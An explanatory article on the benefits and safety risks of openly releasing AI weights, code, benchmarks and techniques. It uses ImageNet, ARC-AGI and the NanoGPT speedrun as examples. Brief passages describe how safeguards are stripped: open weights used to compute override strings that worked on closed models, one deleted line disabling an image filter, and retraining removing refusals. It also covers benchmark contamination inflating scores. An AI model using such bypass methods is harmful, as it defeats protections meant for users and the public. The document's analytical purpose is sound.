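# Open release of AI research tools, benchmarks and techniques: benefits and safety risks

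## What can be released, and why the choice matters

Open release is the practice of making a research paper, software, a test, a dataset or an AI model available to anyone, without screening who takes it. AI researchers have long treated it as the normal way to work. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cited the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a closed-access journal, and the many top conferences that had begun to demand code and datasets along with papers. Open release lets researchers build on one another's results, but it also lets people who mean harm do the same, and a group that regrets publishing a method cannot recall it.

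Most of the public argument concerns finished models that anyone can download, which are only one of the things a research group can release. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review described the dispute in October 2026 as a fight with large commercial stakes, in which Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called for more open American models and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic favoured caution.

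### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, developers run a huge number of examples through the network, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

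Developers train a general-purpose model in stages. Pre-training, on text, images or sound, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses and train it to refuse harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

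Customers rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and software that processes content. To build an AI agent, developers connect a model to tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a store of notes, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They call the connecting software scaffolding, and a group can publish it without publishing any model.

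### What a research group can release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes what each component of an AI system enables an outsider to do. The table below builds on that guide.

| Release | What a recipient can do | What the releaser still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Idea in a paper | Understand the method and build it into other models, given skill and computing power | Only the unwritten know-how |
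| Code | Rebuild the model's structure and train it the same way, given data and chips | Later versions |
| Benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) | Measure and compare models, or train on the questions and inflate the score | Later versions and any questions held back |
| Training data | Study what went into a model, or train a new one | Later versions; licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
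| Weights | Run the model, retrain it for new purposes, remove its safeguards | Licence terms and the official download page, but no existing copy |
| Hosted use | Send requests and sometimes retrain the model through the provider | Filters, monitoring, updates, accounts and withdrawal |

The components matter most in combination. Weights are useless alone, but with the architecture (the code that specifies the network's layers and connections) anyone can run or adapt the model using very little computing power. Someone who has the code but not the weights still has to pay to train the model. In 2023, Meta tried to limit access to the weights of its language model LLaMA by giving them to researchers case by case, but they leaked onto the internet within about a week, according to Seger and colleagues.

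The word "open" covers several of these combinations. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights and training methods of its R1 model but no training data. The Open Source Initiative, a standards body, defines open-source AI by four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Even that definition requires only detailed information about the training data, not the data itself. "Open weights" is a narrower and clearer term, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run the model.

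Developers have options between full secrecy and full openness. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmable, downloadable and fully open. Under structured access, people use a system or dataset under the provider's control and never receive a copy. Under staged release, the developer publishes in steps and watches for misuse between them, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2 in 2019.

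Even when a model is available only as a hosted service, users can train other models on its outputs. In this technique, called distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Closing a user's account does not let the provider retrieve outputs the user has already collected.

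*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes availability from practical access, which it analyses in terms of resources, usability and utility. A well-designed interface can let a malicious user with few computer skills use a model, whether it is open or closed. The distinction also applies to a published method that only a handful of laboratories can afford to try.

### How a technique differs from a model

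A technique is a method for building or training AI systems, such as an architecture, a training rule or a full recipe. It has no safeguards of its own. A better training rule works equally well for a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack and for one that complies, and whoever trains the model decides which it will be. A released model comes with whatever safeguards its developer added, such as filters in the code that runs it or refusals instilled in post-training, but neither kind holds well once the weights are out. Seger and colleagues report that deleting one line of code disables the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and retraining can undo refusals.

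On the other hand, a paper alone is not enough to use a technique. That also takes data, chips and engineers, and often know-how that is shared inside laboratories but never written down. The first to benefit from a published technique are therefore likely to be those who could already train models of that kind.

That barrier falls over time, partly because of techniques themselves. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the mechanism with two functions. Hardware turns an investment *i*, in dollars, into a computing budget *b* = *h*(*i*). Algorithms turn that budget into performance *p* = *f*(*b*). Together:

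*p* = *f*(*h*(*i*))

Cheaper chips improve *h*. Better techniques improve *f*, a gain known as algorithmic progress, and every later training run that uses them benefits.

The effect is clearest in image recognition. The cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, which explains a factor of about four over that period. They also report that better algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months, which explains a factor of about forty. By this rough estimate, better algorithms accounted for most of the fall in cost.

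An improvement in *f* has two consequences, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) earlier described for techniques that get more from the same data. More people can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets more performance from the resources they already have (the performance effect). If all developers can use the technique, those with the most computing power stay ahead and tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Their lead shrinks only where performance hits a ceiling, as it did long ago in reading handwritten digits. If the inventor keeps the technique private, only the inventor's performance rises and the gap widens. Publishing a model, by contrast, gives everyone one fixed level of performance at once, which later models will overtake.

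### Terms for the risks

Research or technology is **dual use** if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Seger and colleagues give the example of ordinary drug-discovery software, which researchers showed could be repurposed to help design chemical weapons.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the broader term **information hazard**, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom calls the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen a data hazard, because the danger lies in the specific details. An idea hazard can be dangerous without such details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. Weights resemble data hazards and techniques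 resemble idea hazards, which is one reason why leaving the code out of a paper may protect less than it seems to. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, and that clumsy suppression can draw attention to the idea it aims to hide.

**Marginal risk** is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A chatbot that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds very little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure:

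1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm exists without open models.
3. List the defences already in place.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low in early 2024, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, since users could tune an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop, and the researchers saw no easy defence. They found six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard.

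The verdict on software depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools than attackers, and it is now dated. In September 2026, according to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Bengio and colleagues raise the more general problem that many releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add a large amount. The risk added by releasing a technique is even harder to assess, because the harm would come through models that nobody has built yet.

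**Capability diffusion** is the spread of an ability from those who first had it to many others. The ImageNet figures show this, since a result that cost over a thousand dollars to reproduce in 2017 was affordable for a schoolchild four years later.

**Differential development** means trying to advance safer technologies ahead of more dangerous ones. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that a developer could use its strongest model to find and repair software flaws before weaker, widely available models could exploit them. Whether this works depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers.

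### The case for openness and the case for caution

One argument for openness is that outsiders can check the work. With a model's weights, independent researchers can look for flaws and study how the model functions inside. Hosted models are less useful for this. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire them, so experiments that relied on them can't be repeated, and that safety filters can block legitimate research, such as simulations of toxic speech online. Weights are not always enough, though. A researcher needs to know what was in the training data to find out whether a model scored well because it had been trained on the test questions.

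Releasing a model's weights also spares other developers the cost of training it. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which Kapoor and colleagues priced at around $6 million. Developers who download the weights can adapt the model to a minority language that large companies neglect, or run it inside a hospital without sending patient records elsewhere. Shared software is also widely used. Smith and colleagues count more than 3.5 billion downloads of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library whose core developers receive funding from the French government.

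Openness also affects who holds power over AI, because the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may output and who may use it. Elizabeth Seger, who argued in a 2023 paper for keeping some future models closed, told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open ones. Smith and colleagues are less sure that openness prevents such concentration, because large firms can open selected components, benefit from outside contributors' work and strengthen their own position.

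The case for caution starts with the developer's loss of control. Once a model is on other people's machines, the developer cannot see how they use it, cut off an abuser or make anyone install a fix, and malicious users have good reason to keep the flawed version. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models to compute character strings that override safeguards, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

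Developers have made some progress on safeguards that survive retraining. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material before training can make a model ten times more resistant to hostile retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. They still consider the protection of open-weight models fundamentally limited. They take no general position on open weights, but say developers should evaluate the risks before release, including by testing what the model can do after someone has retrained it for harm.

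Defenders have little time to prepare. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. By July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the disagreement over release to a few rarely stated beliefs. Some people fear misuse most, while others fear that a few rich laboratories and nations will control the field. People also disagree about whether holding back helps. It may achieve little if another group will soon publish the same result, but computer security researchers routinely delay publishing the details of a flaw to give others time to fix it. Someone who thinks today's systems are harmless may still want publication rules now if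 they expect much more dangerous systems later.

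## Public benchmarks: from ImageNet to ARC-AGI

A benchmark gives recipients less direct power than anything else a research group can release, since nobody can use it to run a chatbot or write malware. It speeds up research by making methods comparable. When many groups report the same kind of score on the same task, each can see which method currently does best, copy it and try to improve it. This speeds up progress on whatever the score measures, which benefits anyone who wants better AI but gives anyone who thinks safety work is already behind a reason to worry.

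### The common task method

The linguist Mark Liberman, of the University of Pennsylvania, calls this way of working the common task method. In the United States it grew out of research on speech recognition. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had stopped funding such work in the 1970s and began again around 1986. This time it had several teams work in parallel on shared data towards numerical goals. The teams competed for the best score and learned from one another. DARPA could judge progress from the scores without relying on each team's description of its own work.

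In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) describes public benchmarks as part of a larger change in how researchers work, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility". He says it requires researchers to share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and set challenges. A challenge has a public dataset, a numerical measure of performance, a group of competitors and a public leaderboard. When all three practices are available through online services that anyone can use without permission, a researcher can rerun another laboratory's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and post the new score.

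Donoho shows what shared data, shared code and competitive challenges each contribute by looking at cases where one is missing. Competitors for the $1 million Netflix prize of 2009 had data and a score but did not widely share their code, so outsiders could not build on it. In much clinical research, scientists can publish their algorithms but must keep patient records private, so nobody can compare the algorithms on the same data. Researchers who share data and code without a challenge have no agreed definition of success and little to attract competitors.

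Donoho argues that these habits, more than any single invention, explain the speed of AI research. In his view, another approach could have taken the place of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) if it had received the same money and attention. This is hard to test because the world's computing capacity had also grown, by Donoho's estimate perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, and no comparable field had the same chips and investment without the sharing. Donoho also concedes that a contest can reward luck. When results are close, the winning entry may be a set of random adjustments, and other researchers can find that out only if they can examine the code.

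### ImageNet and the contest of 2012

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced the ImageNet collection in 2009. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels. They selected 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million images for a yearly contest that began in 2010. They modelled the contest on PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories and about 20,000 images.

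Entrants received training images with labels and test images without them. They sent their predicted labels to a server, learned the results when the competition closed, and met at a workshop where the organisers invited them to explain their methods. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was missing from a program's five highest-ranked labels.

| Year | Winner in image classification | Main method | Top-5 error |
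|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-led team | Hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox-led team | Hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several deep networks averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | Deeper and wider network | 6.7% |
| 2017 | The SENet team | Several deep networks combined | 2.3% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 contest. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights, and they trained it on graphics chips. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team with hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%, almost ten points worse than AlexNet's and slightly worse than the winning score of 2011. The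 organisers changed some of the categories from year to year, so the comparison with 2011 is rough, but it suggests that the older approach had stopped improving.

Because every team had faced the same test, other researchers could see the size of the advance at once. Twenty-one teams had entered in the first three years combined, and 24 entered in 2013 alone. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of the 2013 teams used deep convolutional networks, the type that had won the year before. In 2014, 36 teams entered and the lowest error rate nearly halved. By 2017 it had fallen to 2.251%, as the winners reported in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017).

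The organisers did not screen entrants. One two-person team in 2013 included a student at a Californian high school, and its error was 82%. Groups with more resources took the top places, with a start-up winning in 2013 and Google in 2014. The contest also left a fixed benchmark for later research. Pilz and colleagues could calculate how far training costs had fallen only because the dataset and the accuracy target had stayed the same.

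### Whether years of reuse spoiled the test

A test that a whole field uses for a decade may stop measuring what it once did. Researchers keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes may suit only the particular images in the test, which statisticians call overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, gave workers the original labelling instructions, and ran old and new models on both sets.

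They split the difference between a model's two error rates into three parts. Let *L* be the error rate, *S* the old test set, *S′* the new one, and *D* and *D′* the much larger populations of images from which the two sets are samples. Then:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S′*) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*)] + [*L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*)]

The bracket with *S* and *D* measures the effect of tuning to the old images. The bracket with *D* and *D′* shows whether the new images are harder in general. The remaining bracket is chance variation, which is only about one percentage point either way with 10,000 images.

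Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points in most cases. Tuning was the obvious suspect, but it should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had had the longest time to adapt to the old test. The opposite happened. AlexNet lost 12.5 points, while one of the best models of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

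new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Since the slope is greater than 1, each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. When Recht and colleagues selected only the easiest of their candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test, so the drop came mainly from harder images.

This is good evidence that the public contest had led researchers to better methods. However, on pictures chosen by nearly the same procedure, the models' scores fell by the equivalent of about five years of progress. A benchmark can reliably show which of two methods is better without accurately predicting how well either will perform elsewhere.

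*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation for the lack of overfitting. Image models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them reveals far less about the test set than a thousand unrelated guesses would. The paper also mentions that other researchers had found no overfitting on a new test set for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

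Open release also made the check possible. Recht and colleagues used the developers' published code for all the deep networks and used released weights wherever they could.

### Do records come faster when everyone can see the best solution?

The rush to neural networks after 2012 is one example of a pattern that Yin and Wang looked for in 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks (*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, May 2026). The AI data come from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, and include 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. The eight other datasets cover superconducting materials, protein structures, contests in computational biomedicine, the data-science platforms Kaggle and TopCoder, programming contests on problems with no known fast solution, Formula 1 racing, and laboratory experiments in which volunteers took turns to improve a wheel.

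All nine datasets showed three patterns. First, most attempts fell in long stretches without a new record, separated by short bursts of records. Second, the number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, *n*, but faster than ln *n*, the rate expected if every attempt were an independent random draw. Third, records came in clusters, so the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next usually took. The AI evidence is thinner than it may appear from the totals, because 10,439 algorithms over 385 tasks is only about 27 attempts per task.

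To explain the regularities, Yin and Wang built a simple mathematical model. A solution has many components, each with its own score. With some probability an inventor takes a radical step and draws new random scores for every component. Otherwise the inventor takes an incremental step, which means copying the best solution so far and replacing a single component. Once a replacement beats the old version, work moves on to another component, where improvement is easier again. That is why records cluster. The expected number of records is roughly

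*p* × *n* / ln *n*

where *p* is the share of incremental steps. With *p* close to 1, a thousand attempts yield about 145 records. Independent random draws would yield about seven.

In this model, disclosure works by changing *p*. People can refine the best solution only if they can see it. Otherwise they must improve their own weaker solution or attempt a leap past the best one without being able to examine it. Yin and Wang therefore predict that publishing the best solution speeds up refinement and makes records more frequent.

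The prediction was tested on the programming contests. In the earlier contests every solution was visible from the start, while in later ones the organisers hid solutions for the first two days. Open periods produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed periods of the same length. Records also came faster within individual contests once the solutions became visible, although they normally become rarer with time.

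A model predicts the effect of disclosure in AI, but nobody has tested it causally. The programming contests were not a randomised experiment, since the organisers changed the rules from one period to another and the tasks and entrants may have changed too. The study also counts records without measuring the size of each improvement. When the leading solution is public, entrants can set many records by making tiny changes to it, so 2.3 times as many records need not mean 2.3 times as much improvement. And entering a programming contest costs very little, whereas trying to improve a leading AI model may require very expensive chips. The closest match in AI is a cheap contest with public code, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible.

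The model also predicts that in closed contests, where competitors keep their methods secret, the current record holder's chance of setting the next record falls only as 1/ln *n*, while everyone else's falls as 1/*n*. Ignoring constants, the holder is about 22 times as likely to succeed after 100 attempts and about 145 times after 1,000. Yin and Wang found a widening gap of this kind in data-science contests. If something similar holds for AI, a company that keeps its best methods private gains more than a head start, because only that company can keep making the easy improvements. The finding supports both the argument that openness limits concentration of power and the worry that publication helps everyone catch up, including people the inventor would rather not help.

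### ARC-AGI and the speed of progress in 2026

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorised answers do not help.

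In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes the contests that followed. In 2020, 913 teams competed for $20,000, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Most entrants used this approach for the next three years, a long plateau of the kind Yin and Wang describe. In 2024 the best score reached 53.5% thanks to test-time training, in which a model briefly retrains on a puzzle's examples before answering. The foundation then introduced the harder ARC-AGI-2, on which the 2025 winner scored 24%.

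The 2026 ARC Prize results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with a top score of 91.25%, and that all the winning solutions are open source. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked system, which was built on earlier releases. Its developers started with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, and adapted SGLang, a published program for running language models. They removed parts of the model and stored its numbers less precisely so that it could run without internet access on four modest chips. The system scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many complementary choices rather than any single component, which is consistent with incremental progress.

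ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, receives no instructions, and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the same game. Human testers could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March.

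Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse its earlier work. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It also used an adapted harness. With the standard one it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

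Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the harness with the near-perfect result in September, which is fair only for the last 37 points. With the standard harness, the model scored 62.7%, already far above any score in March. The adapted harness lets a capable model remember more of what it has worked out, but it contains no solutions to the games. A score on a test like this measures a model together with its memory, so comparing two scores requires knowing both. Benchmarks for continual learning go further and test what a system retains from one task to the next.

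### Contamination and private test sets

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, so the model can score well because it has already seen the answers. This can happen by accident, since developers train on huge collections of web pages and people post benchmark questions online.

Organisers respond by keeping part of the test private. The ImageNet organisers have withheld the labels of their test images every year since 2011. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version of ARC-AGI-3 with six games. Entrants could practise on three of them, and the other three decided the ranking. Public scores can mislead even when everyone is honest. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, but Tufa Labs won the contest, finishing with 72.56%.

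Benchmark organisers can keep their questions secret when they test an open model, because they can run it on their own machines, cut off from the internet. To test a hosted model, they have to send the questions to the company that runs it, which could in principle record them. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the question set it uses to test hosted models "semi-private".

Keeping test questions secret does not fully solve the problem, because developers can prepare a model for them without seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this, perhaps millions of times. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, the model will have practised on something close to each of them. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1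 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's colour code.

The transcript shows that the model had been exposed to ARC-AGI data, but not how much this helped its score. The puzzles had been public since 2019 and could have reached the training data by many routes. Still, the reassuring result for ImageNet does not carry over to current models, because most of the image researchers trained on a fixed set of pictures and got only one number from each test, while today's developers can generate millions of practice examples for a benchmark.

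### When a benchmark becomes a training target

Training a model for a test is not always cheating, since practice on programming problems, for example, may make it better at programming. But its score may rise much faster than the ability the test is supposed to measure, and researchers may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

Training for a benchmark may be a more serious safety concern when it succeeds in making the model more capable. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, current reasoning models can learn to automate any domain if the model already has enough knowledge of the subject and there is an exact, automatic way to check answers. A public benchmark with an automatic scoring program meets the second condition, so anyone who releases one also releases a training tool, whatever their intention. This matters little for ARC-AGI's coloured grids, but the scoring program for a test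 of dangerous knowledge could help someone train a more dangerous model.

The foundation's own remedy is to make the hidden tasks unlike any public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, its designers avoided similarities with existing video games and kept the games' informal names secret in case a name hinted at the goal. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. But the less the public examples resemble the hidden test, the less honest entrants can learn from them about whether a method is improving.

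## Shared code: PyTorch and the NanoGPT speedrun

A public score shows researchers which method to copy, but they need working code to copy it. Most of them write that code in a framework, a shared software library for building neural networks. A framework provides ready-made layers, runs the same program on a laptop or on thousands of chips, and calculates how to adjust the network's weights. Most researchers use PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) released in early 2017.

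### Automatic differentiation

To train a network, a program has to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. That rate of change is the derivative of the error with respect to that weight, and the derivatives for all the weights make up the gradient. Frameworks compute the gradient by automatic differentiation.

Take a network with a single weight, *w*. It multiplies its input, 3, by *w*, and the right answer is 7. The error *L* takes two steps to calculate:

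*u* = 3*w*

*L* = (*u* − 7)²

If *w* is 2, then *u* is 6 and the error *L* is 1. The framework records both steps and then goes through them backwards. The derivative of the second step is 2(*u* − 7), which is −2, and the derivative of the first is 3. Multiplying them (the chain rule) gives −6, so a small increase in *w* reduces the error by about six times that amount. If the program raises *w* by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, *u* becomes 6.9 and the error falls from 1 to 0.01.

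A real network has millions or billions of weights, but the framework only needs the derivative of each basic operation, such as multiplying or squaring. One backward pass then gives the derivatives for every weight.

Without such a tool, researchers worked out the derivatives on paper and wrote a second program to run the network backwards. Whenever they changed the network, they had to change both programs. Mistakes were hard to notice, because a network with a slightly wrong gradient often still learns, but less well. Anyone who wanted to use graphics chips also had to write low-level code for them, as Alex Krizhevsky did for AlexNet.

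Frameworks took over this work in stages. Torch, which began at the Swiss research institute Idiap in 2002, supplied layers with the backward step already written, so researchers had to derive it only for layers of their own. Theano, from the University of Montreal, derived the gradient of a whole calculation automatically and translated it into code for graphics chips. Google released TensorFlow, which worked similarly, in 2015. Users of both originally had to define the whole calculation before running any of it, which made errors awkward to trace. PyTorch records the steps while an ordinary Python program runs, so researchers can use normal loops and debugging tools.

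### What frameworks have measurably changed

Researchers switched to PyTorch quickly. In 2019, Horace He counted conference papers for the online magazine *The Gradient* and found that 69% of those at the computer-vision conference CVPR that used either PyTorch or TensorFlow used PyTorch. A year earlier, a minority did.

The effect on research output is much less certain. Automatic differentiation plausibly let more people try more ideas, since it turned days of algebra and debugging into a few lines of code. But more money and better chips arrived at the same time, which is a problem for Donoho's explanation too, and we can't separate the causes by counting users.

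Researchers can measure how much a change in the framework speeds up a fixed task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one record came from upgrading to PyTorch 2.5.0 alone, which cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. Another entrant adopted FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool, and went from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. These are large gains for little work by the entrants, but run times don't measure how much more science anyone did.

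### The NanoGPT speedrun

The contest began with code that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published in May 2024 to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2. This model has 124 million weights, and training it took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Keller Jordan turned this into a race to reach the same quality faster on the same hardware.

The target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Loss measures how badly the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word). A loss of 3.28 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

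Jordan's rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) let entrants change almost everything else. Entrants may not alter the stream of training or test text. They must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% probability of getting such a result by luck. After the 21st record, Jordan also banned certain software settings, because one of them saved about three seconds of timed running but added 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

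| Record | Date | Minutes before | Minutes after | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | 45 | 31.4 | Better-tuned step size and a newer way to encode word positions |
| 3 | October 2024 | 31.4 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for updating the weights |
| 7 | October 2024 | 13.1 | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch |
| 12 | November 2024 | 7.2 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, with much longer stretches of text |
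| 18 | January 2025 | 3.57 | 3.4 | One setting lowered from 30 to 15 |
| 20 | January 2025 | 3.14 | 2.99 | Several small changes from six contributors |

By March 2026 the training time had fallen to about 86 seconds. In June an automated research system from the company Recursive cut it from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, according to the company's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). The new time is about 35 times as fast as the starting point. At roughly $24 an hour for eight chips, the cost of one training run has fallen from about $18 to about 50 cents.

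Much of this progress came from work published elsewhere. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times. Inventions became more common as entrants used up the existing literature, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

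In a July follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that contributors had spent about 1,650 hours on the speedrun by April 2026, worth some $250,000 at a junior AI researcher's wage. Original ideas took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as copied ones. The hours are largely a language model's guesses, which matched contributors' own estimates only weakly, and they leave out the work of whoever first had the copied idea. Even so, the ratio gives a rough sense of how much labour an open paper saves its readers.

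Later records came from many small steps, much as in Yin and Wang's model of contests with visible solutions. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, each saving between half a second and four seconds. Each further 1% gain cost about the same, roughly $2,500 of labour, as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although METR had expected the cost to rise as the easy ideas ran out.

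It matters for safety whether these tricks also work on large models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* warns that the contest misses effects that appear only at larger scales and that entrants exploit quirks of the benchmark. Jordan agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to scale, but reports that the October 2024 recipe, when used to train a model with 1.5 billion weights (twelve times the usual size), matched the largest GPT-2 on a standard test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. In January 2026 Karpathy put the cost of beating the original GPT-2 at about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, and said that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

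### Muon, from a contest entry to trillion-weight models

Muon is the clearest case of a speedrun technique that large developers adopted. It is an optimiser, a rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. The simplest optimiser moves each weight against its derivative, as in the example with *w*. Adam, long the usual choice for language models, also adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon treats a whole layer's weights as one matrix, a grid of numbers.

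An update to a matrix combines several independent directions, each with its own strength. A few are usually much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary step mostly follows those. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps, then keeps its directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so the network also learns from the weaker ones. If the averaged gradient is *USV*ᵀ, where *S* holds the strengths, Muon replaces it with approximately *UV*ᵀ.

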